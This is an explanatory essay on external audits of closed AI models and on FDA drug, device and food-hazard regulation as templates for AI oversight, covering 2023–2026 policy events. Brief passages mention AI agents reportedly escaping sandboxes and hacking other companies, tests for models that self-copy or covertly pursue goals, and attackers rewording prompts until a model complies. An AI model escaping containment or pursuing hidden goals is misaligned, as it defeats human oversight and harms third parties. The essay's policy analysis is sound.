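# External audit of closed AI models and the product-safety regulator as a template

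## Closed AI models, audits and what product-safety regulators do

In an external audit of an AI company, an independent body checks the company's claims, systems and practices against stated standards, using information the public cannot see. Such audits matter most for closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service, because customers, governments and researchers have few other ways to check the developer's claims about them. Other industries already depend on outside checks. Accountants examine company books, laboratories test electrical goods, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether new drugs may be sold and inspects food factories. Since 2016, a number of lawyers, scientists and AI executives have argued that AI needs a similar regulator.

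### What outsiders can and cannot see

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful output. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, call a model closed, or proprietary, if the public can reach it only through a controlled channel such as a chat product or an application programming interface (API). An API lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The developer of an open model puts the weights up for download, so anyone can run the model, inspect it or train it further. The developer can still keep the training data and its safety records private.

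An outsider tests a closed model by entering prompts and reading the outputs. Researchers call this black-box access. A patient tester can learn a good deal from it about how the model behaves, but much less about why. White-box access, at the other end of the scale, includes the weights, the training data and the development documents.

When a company keeps its training data secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a model's high test score reflects skill or mostly memory of questions that were in the data. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained about GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, that "we don't know what it's trained on" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024, official transcript).

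The product a customer uses also includes more than the model. The developer adds a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message), filters that block some requests or answers, and often tools such as web search. It can change any of these overnight without changing the product's name. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal with nearly fifty authors, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that such changes can make a correct finding about a system misleading within days or weeks.

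A developer may run its most dangerous systems only in-house, or give selected customers a version with fewer safeguards, and testing the public product reveals little about either. Companies publish some safety test results, but Brundage and colleagues point out that these rarely give the exact test conditions or let a reader judge whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

Part of this secrecy is reasonable. Publishing a detailed account of how someone might misuse a model to make a biological weapon would help the person it is meant to stop, and anyone who stole the weights would have the company's product. Publishing everything is therefore a poor answer, and the case for audits is that someone outside the company can read the confidential material and publish a conclusion that others can rely on.

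### Evaluation, verification and audit

People use "testing" and "auditing" loosely, but a company can truthfully say that outsiders tested its model even if nobody audited it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the senators at the same hearing that before a release his company "engages external experts for detailed reviews and independent audits". That phrase alone does not specify what the experts could see or what standard they applied.

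An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, though Brundage and colleagues also use the word for measurements of the company. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power went into training. In an audit, which can include both, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, then gives assurance that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards.

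Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses nearly every request for help in making a nerve agent. A researcher who sends the model a thousand such requests and counts the refusals is doing an evaluation. Someone who checks the company's logs to confirm that it tested the version it later released is doing verification. An auditor would do both, and would also ask whether staff use an unfiltered copy internally, who approved the release, and whether the approval process matches the company's stated policy. Confidence in the result should depend on the auditor's access and effort, which Brundage and colleagues grade on four assurance levels.

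A developer's own safety team can see everything, but it works for a company that is racing to release products. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on such teams to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early to meet a launch date. Outside auditors do not have that conflict, or not in the same form, but they have less access, usually under a private contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can also influence when they test, what they test and what they publish, so external auditors are not necessarily independent.

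A small field of outside testers already exists. Those listed by Hurel and colleagues include METR, which measures how much substantial work an AI system can do, Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals, and Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity. Governments test too: the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. There is some evidence that outside testing helps, since the UK institute and its US counterpart found safety problems before release that developers then dealt with. But testing is narrower than auditing, and the evidence comes from interested parties. Brundage works at an institute devoted to AI auditing, and several of his co-authors work for organisations that test models.

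### The three parts of product-safety regulation

**Approval before release** is what most people have in mind when they mention the FDA. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the agency, defines it in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024) as a regime in which the regulator makes a firm experiment on a new product before marketing it, then uses the data to decide whether the firm may sell it. Both parts are necessary. Governments demand fees, forms and tests from many businesses before they open, and Carpenter does not count those as approval regulation. The experiments are the main cost to the firm, and because the regulator probably sets a higher bar than the firm would set for itself, the firm has a reason to run more of them than it otherwise would.

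Under **preventive controls with inspection**, the producer writes a plan that identifies the hazards in its process and sets limits to control them, then monitors those limits and records what it did when something went wrong. For example, a dairy names bacteria as a hazard, sets a minimum temperature and time for heating the milk, logs each batch, and notes what happened to any batch that fell short. Inspectors can visit and read the plan and the logs. The agency doesn't have to approve the milk before the dairy sells it, so the system depends on honest records and on inspectors who know what to look for.

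**Surveillance with recall** begins once the product is in use. The regulator collects reports of injuries and side effects, searches other data for patterns, orders new warnings or further studies, and in the worst case takes the product off the market. A recall depends on finding what people have already bought. In 1937 an American manufacturer dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing the mixture for toxicity. As deaths mounted, the company tried an informal recall but told nobody why. More than a hundred people died before the FDA tracked down and destroyed the rest.

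The FDA combines these parts differently from one product to another. It mostly inspects food rather than approving it before sale, and the US Department of Agriculture handles much of the meat. It requires trials and approval for new drugs. It sorts medical devices by risk and requires full premarket approval only for Class III, the most innovative and dangerous devices. "An FDA for AI" can therefore mean at least three things.

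| FDA model | Before sale | After sale | What it would mean for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Usually no approval; the producer keeps a hazard plan | Inspections; recall of unsafe goods | A developer releases a model when it chooses, but keeps a hazard plan and records that inspectors can read |
| Drugs | Trials in stages, then an FDA decision | Injury reports, further trials, new warnings, removal | No release until a regulator has reviewed the test results and agreed |
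| Medical devices | Depends on risk class; full approval for Class III | Injury and failure reports, new warnings, removal | A regulator sorts models by risk and demands approval only for the top tier |

### Where the proposal came from

The lawyer Andrew Tutt set out the idea first in a blog post and then at length in a law journal. *An FDA For Algorithms* (Tutt, 2016) starts from a collision three weeks earlier between a Google self-driving car and a bus in California, after which Google's engineers were unsure how much the car was to blame. The legal scholar Ryan Calo had argued in 2014 for a federal commission on robotics, but Tutt thought it better to regulate algorithms, whether or not they were inside a robot.

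Tutt (2017) made his full argument the next year in *An FDA for Algorithms*. Machine-learning programs work out their own rules from data, so even their makers often cannot predict or explain a failure. When IBM's Watson answered "Toronto" to a *Jeopardy!* clue about US cities, its engineers could offer several explanations but were not certain of any. Tutt argued that lawsuits would correct such errors too slowly, because buyers cannot judge the risk and victims cannot easily trace the harm to a person. He added that errors in a car or a power grid could do very serious harm. Many drugs pose a similar problem because nobody fully understands how they work, so the FDA relies on controlled trials instead.

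The agency he proposed would classify algorithms by complexity and danger, set performance and design standards, and require disclosure. Only certain classes would need approval, which the agency would grant once the developer had shown that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use and that adequate measures would prevent harmful misuse. This is closer to how the FDA regulates medical devices than to how it regulates drugs.

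Tutt argued that it was not too early for a regulator, because algorithms would probably go from "too soon" to "too late" with very little time in between. His evidence was mostly historical. Congress set purity and labelling rules for food and drugs in 1906 but added review before sale only in 1938, after the 1937 poisonings. It tightened the rules on trials after thalidomide, a sedative whose approval the FDA was still holding up in the United States, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children worldwide. Tutt hoped Congress would regulate algorithms before they caused deaths. The history supports his claim that disasters produce regulators, but it is weaker support for the claim that drug-style approval suits software. His own examples, a quiz player and a driving system, each had one job, whereas a general-purpose model has no single intended use for which anyone could prove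 it effective.

The idea reached a much larger audience on 16 May 2023, when Altman and Marcus testified at a Senate hearing. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for specific rules. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also proposed set tests before deployment, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control, and independent audits of whether the model met the thresholds. He said elsewhere in the session that the licence was meant for much more powerful future systems, not the models of 2023.

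Marcus asked for "a safety review like we use with the FDA" before widespread deployment. A developer would have to make a safety case, an argument with evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms, and outside scientists would judge it. He also wanted an agency that would keep monitoring after release and could "call things back". Altman's scheme, with its threshold, resembles medical device regulation, while Marcus's is closer to drug regulation with a recall power added, though he told the senators that he was no expert on agencies.

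Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both. She thought Congress should regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest. She saw no need for a new agency, because existing regulators could act in their own fields and a new one might delay action. When Senator Chris Coons said those regulators lacked money and legal powers, she agreed. Tutt had already argued in 2017 against dividing algorithms among agencies, because the same algorithm could face one set of rules in a car and another in a drone.

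Two days after Altman's testimony, Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch introduced a bill for a federal commission to oversee digital platforms. Other proposals from that year included requiring a government licence to deploy the most capable models widely. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson called licensing a recipe for "technological stagnation". The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, saw merit in making companies vet their systems before release, but it worried that the approval process might become a formality and that the industry could capture it.

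In January 2024, Carpenter made the more basic complaint that the debate relied on vague metaphors. He argued that approval works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product, find the firm and where it operates, list most of what might go wrong, and estimate the odds. He doubted that any of this would carry over easily to the most advanced AI.

It is still unclear whether any part of the product-safety template fits a product that its maker can change daily and sell for almost any purpose. It is also unclear what an outside audit of such a product must examine before anyone should rely on it. At the start of the 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Durbin raised the question of whether the people who write the rules can keep up with the people who build the models, saying that the Senate's founders had meant it to "slow things down."

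## Approval before release, as for drugs and medical devices

The strictest version of "an FDA for AI" would follow the rules for drugs. The FDA approves or rejects a drug after years of experiments that it helps to plan, and its decision covers only the use the company applied for. Both features make the system hard to copy for AI models.

### How the FDA approves a drug

A company first tests a new compound in cells and animals, then files an investigational new drug application, a request to test the compound in people. The FDA has 30 days to object. If it does not, and an independent ethics board approves the plan, trials can begin.

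*Safe before sale* (2023), a study by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute of the FDA as a model for regulating AI, gives typical sizes and lengths for the three phases of drug trials. A Phase 1 trial tests for a safe dose in fewer than 100 participants over several months. Phase 2 enrols up to several hundred people with the disease for up to two years to see whether the drug seems to work and what side effects it has. Phase 3 has up to 3,000 volunteers and can last one to four years. In the later phases, researchers usually assign patients at random to either the new drug or a placebo or existing treatment. Before a trial starts, the company and the FDA agree on its endpoints, the outcomes that will count as success or failure, such as deaths within a year.

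The company then submits the results, its manufacturing data and a proposed label in a new drug application. FDA staff check the data, may inspect the company's records and sites, and sometimes ask a committee of outside experts for advice. They decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the use named on the label. Under an agreement with the industry that runs to September 2027, the FDA aims to decide nine in ten standard applications for new active ingredients within ten months. The target is six months for drugs that would significantly improve treatment of a serious condition. Both periods begin after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so the expected wait from submission is about twelve months for a standard application and eight for the faster review.

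### How the FDA reviews devices

Most medical devices never go through anything like a drug trial, and the route depends on the risk class.

| Route | Typical devices | What the maker must show | FDA's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Most of Class I, such as bandages | General quality rules only | No review |
| 510(k) notification | Most of Class II | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale | 90 days |
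| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | General rules plus special controls are enough to make it safe and effective | 150 days |
| Premarket approval | Class III | Scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually including clinical trials | 180 days, or 320 with an expert panel |

The FDA's review-time targets count only the days when the agency has the file, so the total wait is longer when it sends questions back to the maker.

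Only about 2 per cent of software sold as a medical device falls into Class III, but the Ada Lovelace Institute uses an invented Class III product to show how the system works. The software finds a suitable vein in a patient's arm and guides a robotic arm to take blood. Its developer tests it on 50 patients at each of 15 sites and aims for 98 per cent accuracy. Everyone involved knows what the product is for and what counts as a failure.

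### Why approval covers a use

The FDA approves a drug for a particular use because every drug has risks, and how much risk is acceptable depends on the illness. Most patients would accept nausea and hair loss from a cancer treatment but not from a headache pill. In 1998 the agency approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women. A company may advertise only the approved use. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other conditions, and the FDA relies on their training and fear of lawsuits to keep those prescriptions reasonable.

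The developer's stated purpose for software also helps determine whether the FDA can regulate it. An app sold for detecting irregular heartbeats is a medical device. A general chatbot that answers questions about irregular heartbeats usually is not, as long as the developer does not offer it for diagnosis or treatment.

A general-purpose model may help one person with an essay, another with a security flaw in a bank's software and a third with chest pain. An error rate acceptable for the essay could be fatal for the person with chest pain. No regulator could add up the benefits and risks of all those uses, and people use the model without going through a doctor.

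Regulators could approve applications instead of models. A 2024 AI Now Institute study of the FDA comparison found that approval fits applications better than the base models underneath them. A tutoring app has a purpose and a known group of users, so its maker can run a trial in schools. But someone who wants help with a cyberattack will go to the most capable general model he can reach, so approving applications does little about the hazards that have worried governments most. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore recommended one approval for the base model and another for applications in critical or high-risk areas, where existing regulators such as those for health or finance would decide.

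### What a trial of a closed model would look like

To put a closed model through something like drug review, a regulator would have to treat a particular version of the model, with its system prompt, filters and tools, as the product. If the regulator applied the rules strictly, the developer would need a new review whenever it changed any of these.

The claim to be proved is harder to define for a general model. The maker of blood-drawing software can claim that it finds veins, but for a general model the regulator would probably ask only for safety claims, such as that the model as sold gives an untrained person no substantial help in making a biological weapon. The developer would need a separate claim for each serious hazard, and even if it proved them all, the model could still cause a harm that nobody had listed. Without any measured benefit, the regulator would also have nothing to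 weigh the risks against.

Researchers testing a heart drug can use heart attacks as the endpoint. Nobody would wait for a biological attack to measure a model's risk, so the endpoint would have to be a stand-in, such as the model's score on laboratory troubleshooting questions or the share of simulated break-ins it completes. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe how the FDA also uses stand-ins, and now approves drugs in some fields mostly on "surrogate endpoints" such as tumour growth. Doctors can check later whether patients with smaller tumours lived longer, but Carpenter and Ezell find no well-established indicators for catastrophic risks from AI.

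The comparison group would be people trying the same task with a search engine, or with the models already on sale. If the comparison is with existing models and each new one is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, the small increases could add up to a large risk without any model failing the test. The 510(k) route for medical devices has the same weakness, because a device can qualify by resembling an older one that itself qualified by resembling another.

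The nearest equivalent to a drug's dose is the amount of access to a model, meaning how many people can use it, how long it can work on a task, what tools it has and which safeguards are on. A developer could increase access in stages, from a few testers to selected customers and then to everyone. The ethics differ, though, because a volunteer in a Phase 1 trial agrees to a risk that falls mostly on the volunteer, while a misused model may harm people who have never used it.

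Sample size is less of a problem for AI models than for drugs. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular injury, researchers can be 95 per cent confident only that its true rate is below about one in 1,000. (If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no case among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*.) Testers can send a model a million prompts, and if none produces a particular failure, the limit drops to about three in a million. But the calculation holds only if the test prompts are a fair sample of what users will send, and a person who wants a weapon will keep rewording the request until the model complies.

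### The case for a gate

An approval requirement makes the developer show that a model is safe enough, and hand over the evidence, before selling it. Without that requirement, a regulator who suspects that a model is dangerous has to prove it, mostly with information that the developer holds. This shift in the burden of proof is probably the best argument for the FDA comparison, and it is especially strong for closed models.

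The Ada Lovelace Institute based its recommendation on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts. It judged general-purpose models to be at least as complex as Class III medical devices and more novel, with risks that could be just as severe. A fault in one model can also spread to every product that other companies have built on it. The institute recommended requiring approval just before release, because that is the most obvious point at which risks start to spread, and it wanted outside audits to be part of the process. It acknowledged that the exact risks were unclear and that risk modelling was poor or non-existent. This uncertainty is a reason to require proof of safety before release, but it also means that nobody could say what proof would be adequate.

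Requiring approval also gives companies a reason to behave well between approval decisions. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies earn more from their newest products than from old ones, so even a profitable firm needs the regulator's good opinion for its next application. AI developers replace their models much more often than drug companies replace drugs, so the same pressure would probably work on them.

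### When approval regulation fails

Carpenter and Ezell sort the conditions for approval regulation under scope, observability and enforceability, and frontier AI has trouble with all of them.

Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule, so the FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients. But developers and their customers modify AI models by training them further or connecting them to new tools, so a regulator who finds a safety problem in one version cannot be sure that the others share it.

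Drug reviewers have measured hazards such as liver damage for decades and can estimate their probability. Carpenter and Ezell apply to AI the economist Frank Knight's idea of uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign odds to them. They suspect that the real position is worse because some of the events are not on anyone's list. Testers tend to look for failures they have already imagined. Similarly, the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

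A drug trial is hard to run in secret because hospitals, ethics boards and the FDA all have to know about it. An AI developer, however, can test a model on its own computers and tell nobody about a result it dislikes. Bank regulators see much more. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners in US government agencies, who see hundreds of figures from each bank every quarter.

Approval before release may also come too late. A drug that fails review goes unused, but someone can steal an unreleased model, and its developer can use it in-house. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, describes how, in the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped the sandboxes (closed computing environments) meant to contain them and hacked into other companies. A rule that applied only at public release would not cover what a model does during its developer's own tests.

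Enforcement looks somewhat easier. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data-centre operators could notice an unreported attempt, and only a few companies can afford it. Closed models are also easier to regulate because the developer keeps control of the product and the regulator knows whom to contact. These advantages don't help much if a developer moves to a country with weaker rules.

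Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work. The FDA took most of a century to build the present system, and European drug regulators, once laxer, moved towards the American standard instead of weakening it. But they concede that learning gradually is a poor plan if the first serious accident is one that people cannot recover from.

### What waiting costs

A long-standing complaint about the FDA is that slow decisions also kill people, though nobody can identify the victims. The standard example is beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs. In November 1981 the FDA approved one of them, timolol, for preventing deaths after a heart attack. Estimates at the time put the benefit at 7,000 to 10,000 lives a year, and doctors abroad had been using beta-blockers for more than ten years. Critics such as the economist David Friedman multiplied the yearly estimate by the length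 of the delay and blamed the agency for close to 100,000 deaths.

FDA caution may well have led to deaths, but the multiplication that gives 100,000 is too simple, because it includes years in which nobody had good evidence that the treatment worked. In most of those years foreign doctors were prescribing beta-blockers for chest pain and high blood pressure. The large Norwegian trial that showed timolol saving heart-attack patients came out in April 1981, about eight months before the FDA's approval. Another beta-blocker, practolol, had shown encouraging results in 1975, but it damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use. American doctors had been free to prescribe a third, propranolol, since the late 1960s.

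Approving drugs too hastily can also kill patients. In the 1980s the FDA approved encainide and flecainide, which suppress irregular heartbeats, and many doctors gave them to heart-attack survivors, assuming that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths. Researchers then tested the drugs against placebo. Although the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, 63 of the 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

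A regulator cannot count on approving a product early and checking it later. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

In one respect, delay would do more harm with AI models than with drugs. A drug can sell for decades, whereas *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the LessWrong forum, puts the product cycle of a frontier model at less than 90 days. A developer that waited ten months for a decision would launch an outdated model. The delay could also leave hospitals and banks without the best tools for finding flaws in their software while attackers used foreign models. But general-purpose models have no equivalent of the timolol trial, so nobody can say how many deaths a month's delay would cause.

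### How the FDA handles software that changes

The FDA has already had to deal with products that change after approval, though on a smaller scale. In 2017 it began a precertification pilot with nine companies, including Apple and Samsung. The plan was to examine how each company designs, tests and monitors its software, then give trusted companies a lighter review of each product. The agency ended the pilot in 2022 and reported that it could not put the approach into practice under its existing legal powers. Congress had told it to judge devices, so it would need a new law to offer lighter reviews based on its assessment of the company.

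A more modest idea survived, and in December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. Once the plan is approved, it can make those changes without another review, though a new use of the device still needs new approval. The maker of the blood-drawing software might get permission in advance to retrain it on pictures from new cameras, as long as its accuracy stayed above 98 per cent.

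A similar plan could cover routine updates to a closed model's filters or system prompt, with a fresh review if the model's score on a dangerous-capability test rose above a set level. It would work less well for a new generation of models, because the plan has to describe changes in advance and developers cannot always predict what a larger training run will produce.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking for comments on how to assess their risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. One idea in the paper is a competency assessment like those for physicians. This would be a big change for an agency that approves products for specific uses, because a medical licence lets a doctor treat whatever condition a patient has. But a doctor who passes the exams can usually handle easier cases, and it is less safe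 to assume this of a model. The paper does not yet bind anyone.

### The White House and "an FDA for AI"

In April 2026 Anthropic, a leading US developer, announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and the Trump administration began to discuss reviewing such models before release. On television around the start of May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the plan to the FDA. The White House chief of staff reportedly played down the remark within the administration (Görgen 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*).

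The draft executive order was much weaker than the comparison suggested. Developers could choose to give the government early access to their most capable models, for up to 90 days, and the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, would test them in secret. A clause ruled out compulsory licensing. President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed the signing at short notice, telling reporters that the order "could have been a blocker" to the US lead over China. Görgen, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had each spoken to Trump in the hours before the postponement.

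Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It cut the government's early access to a model to a maximum of 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The NSA's director decides which models the order covers, using a classified test of hacking ability, and the order keeps its clause against licensing. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands On AI Oversight* (2026) still calls the order a notable departure for an administration that had resisted AI regulation.

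Commentators disagreed about what was left. Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right* objects that a voluntary scheme cannot bind an unwilling developer. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), thought that the order ruled out an FDA for AI but created the measuring tool such an agency would need.

Ten days later the government showed that it could stop a release without a licensing law. On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and the public lost access to them. Four members of Congress from both parties asked the department what legal authority and criteria it had used (Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group, which it said was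 at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the company for a wide launch.

During those twelve days, Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House AI adviser, told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI". He said there would never be an agency under Trump that made developers hire "a team of lawyers" before a release, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

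The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), argued that a licensing system for AI models already existed in practice. The centre is a persistent critic of Trump, but its main evidence is OpenAI's own statement and the Commerce Department's action. The system it describes is not approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it, because that requires a regulator to demand tests and then decide on the results. The government could block a model, but developers had no published standard to meet, whereas a drug company that the FDA turns down can read the rules and go to court. The administration finished its framework for voluntary testing in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many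 Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covered.

In late September the White House moved towards self-policing, with a voluntary accord in which six companies promised safety audits. By early December, however, Congress had three serious bills or drafts. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department some power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the drug rules, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The government would rely on independent verification organisations to do the testing, so the approval would be only as reliable as their work.

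## Hazard plans and inspections, as for food

A food company in the United States can sell a new soup without asking the FDA. The agency regulates the factory instead, so the company has to register, follow a written hazard plan and let inspectors in. An AI regulator that worked this way would avoid one of the main difficulties in copying the drug rules, having to make a decision every time a developer changed a model. But its effectiveness would depend heavily on how often inspectors came.

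### What needs approval and what does not

The FDA oversees nearly 80 per cent of the US food supply, according to *FDA Food Safety Inspections* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Businesses at home and abroad that make, process, pack or store food for Americans generally must register with the agency. About 75,000 domestic and 125,000 foreign sites were subject to FDA inspection in 2023. *Welcome to the Machine*, a summary by food-industry lawyers (Minsk, Dona and colleagues), explains that a 2015 rule also requires registered businesses to have a written food safety plan. The rule implements the Food Safety Modernization Act, which Congress passed after decades of narrower rules for particular foods. Farms, shops and restaurants are exempt.

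Companies can generally sell food without the FDA's prior approval, but new additives are an exception. A company that wants to use a new preservative must give the FDA extensive evidence that it is safe for the proposed use, then wait for permission. The company can skip this step if qualified experts generally recognise the ingredient as safe, a status known as GRAS. It may decide for itself that the ingredient qualifies, and the FDA encourages but does not require it to report the decision.

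Minsk and colleagues cite a CNN report that nearly 99 per cent of new chemicals in food and food packaging since 2000 reached the market by this route. In March 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that he intended to close it. The figure doesn't show that the chemicals are dangerous, and many are probably harmless, but it does show that companies usually choose their own judgement over a demanding review when they can. A law that required approval only for dangerous AI models would have the same loophole if each developer decided whether its own model was dangerous. The FDA can challenge a GRAS decision later with a warning letter or a ban, but only if it finds out about the decision.

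### Why testing the finished product was not enough

The written food safety plan comes from the US space programme. Vomiting inside a space suit could kill an astronaut, so in the early 1960s NASA, the US Army's Natick laboratories and the food company Pillsbury set out to make food that was almost certain to be free of germs. They began by testing the finished product. NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone* reports that the team destroyed batch after batch when tests found problems. According to Food Safety Magazine, manufacturers had to test so much of the food that little was left to eat.

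The reason is statistical. Suppose that 1 per cent of the packets in a large batch contain a dangerous germ and a technician opens 60 packets chosen at random. By the same calculation as for rare injuries in a drug trial, the chance that all 60 are clean is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 per cent, which leaves only a 45 per cent chance of finding the problem. With a failure rate of *p* and *n* packets tested, the chance of catching at least one bad packet is

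1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad packet when 1 per cent are bad, the technician must test about 299. If one packet in a million is bad, the number rises to about 3 million. Every test also destroys the packet, and results can take days. Food Engineering says that most companies' sampling programmes cannot detect low levels of contamination, that finding a germ in fresh produce is often luck, and that by then the produce may be near the end of its shelf life.

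A computer can easily send an AI model 3 million prompts, but a person who spent one minute judging each answer would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Testers therefore usually have another program do most of the marking. If that program flags only half of the bad answers, the effective failure rate is *p*/2 and the tester needs twice as many prompts.

The prompts must also be independent. The formula would count 300 rewordings of one question about nerve gas as 300 samples, but a tester may learn little more from them than from the original question, because the model is likely to treat them all alike.

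This kind of testing is useful for accidental failures if the sample of prompts is fair, but even a low failure rate can produce many failures. A service that answered 100 million requests a day and failed on one in a million would fail about 100 times a day.

Deliberate misuse is different because attackers can also make many attempts. If a model gives in to a forbidden request once in every hundred independent attempts, someone who tries 299 times has a 95 per cent chance of getting an answer. A developer could truthfully say that this model refuses 99 per cent of such requests. Unlike bacteria in food, attackers also look for weaknesses that testing missed. They learn from what nearly worked instead of choosing prompts at random, and once one of them finds a wording that works, others can copy it.

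### The seven steps of a hazard plan

NASA responded by controlling the process. Paul Lachance of NASA and Howard Bauman, a microbiologist at Pillsbury, borrowed from methods engineers used to look for weak points in spacecraft. They looked for each point where something harmful could get into the food, worked out how to prevent or remove it, and took frequent measurements there. Their method became Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP.

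FDA's *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997), which a committee of government, industry and university experts wrote, sets out the system in seven steps. A dairy might follow them like this:

1. **Analyse the hazards.** A team from production, engineering and microbiology draws a diagram of the process from raw milk to carton. It lists what could cause illness or injury, and keeps the hazards that are reasonably likely to do so if nobody controls them.
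2. **Find the critical control points.** These are the steps where control is essential to prevent a hazard, remove it or reduce it to an acceptable level. Heating the milk is one.
3. **Set critical limits.** A common limit for milk is at least 72°C for at least 15 seconds.
4. **Monitor.** An instrument records the temperature and flow throughout the day.
5. **Correct.** If the temperature falls too low, the dairy diverts the milk, reheats or discards it, and finds out what went wrong.
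6. **Verify.** Somebody checks the thermometer, reads the logs and tests samples of milk to confirm that the whole system works.
7. **Keep records** of the plan, the measurements and the corrections.

The dairy monitors temperature because a thermometer reading is immediate, while the results of a test for bacteria come too late to stop the milk. Laboratory tests are still used in the sixth step. The guidelines also call for validation, meaning scientific evidence that the plan would control the hazards if everyone followed it. A dairy could have perfect logs, but its plan would be useless if the limit were 50°C, which is too low to pasteurize milk.

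HACCP spread slowly, usually after people had died. Pillsbury presented it at a conference in 1971. After canned soup killed two people that summer, the canning industry asked the FDA for rules, and in 1973 makers of low-acid canned food became the first to be regulated under HACCP. Rules for meat, poultry, seafood and juice followed an outbreak of *E. coli* in 1993. According to the NASA account, the meat industry lobbied for regulation to win back its customers. Distrust of the industry's motives may also have contributed; an article from IFT, the Institute of Food Technologists, gives it as the reason HACCP became compulsory.

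The 2011 Act extended a broader version, called preventive controls, to most other registered food makers, and the last of them had until 2018 to comply. The plan must cover heating, chilling, cleaning, mix-ups with allergens and, where an ingredient carries a hazard, the choice and checking of suppliers. The company chooses its methods, but it must control any hazard that a person knowledgeable about safe food production would want controlled. Failing to notice an obvious danger is therefore no excuse.

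Before HACCP, factories did not have to keep safety records, so an inspector saw only the conditions on the day of the visit. Jenny Scott, an FDA adviser quoted in the NASA article, said that inspectors "still poke and sniff", but records now show whether a plant keeps its process under control between visits.

It is harder to say how much illness HACCP has prevented. Scott noted that companies improved their prevention while health officials improved their detection of outbreaks, so the figures reflect both changes. Between the 1990s and the early 2000s, the number of known *Salmonella* outbreaks generally rose, but the number of confirmed cases in them fell. This is encouraging but not proof, and the article's other sources are mostly executives of food companies that use the system.

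### A hazard plan for a closed model

Several leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that look much like hazard plans. The frameworks list the severe risks that a company tests for, describe the level of ability at which a model would become dangerous, and set out what the company will do if a model reaches that level.

| HACCP step | At a dairy | Nearest equivalent in an AI safety framework |
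|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | List of germs, chemicals and foreign objects | List of severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks |
| Critical control point | Heating | Tests before release, filters on requests and answers, limits on who may use the model |
| Critical limit | Minimum temperature and time | Capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards |
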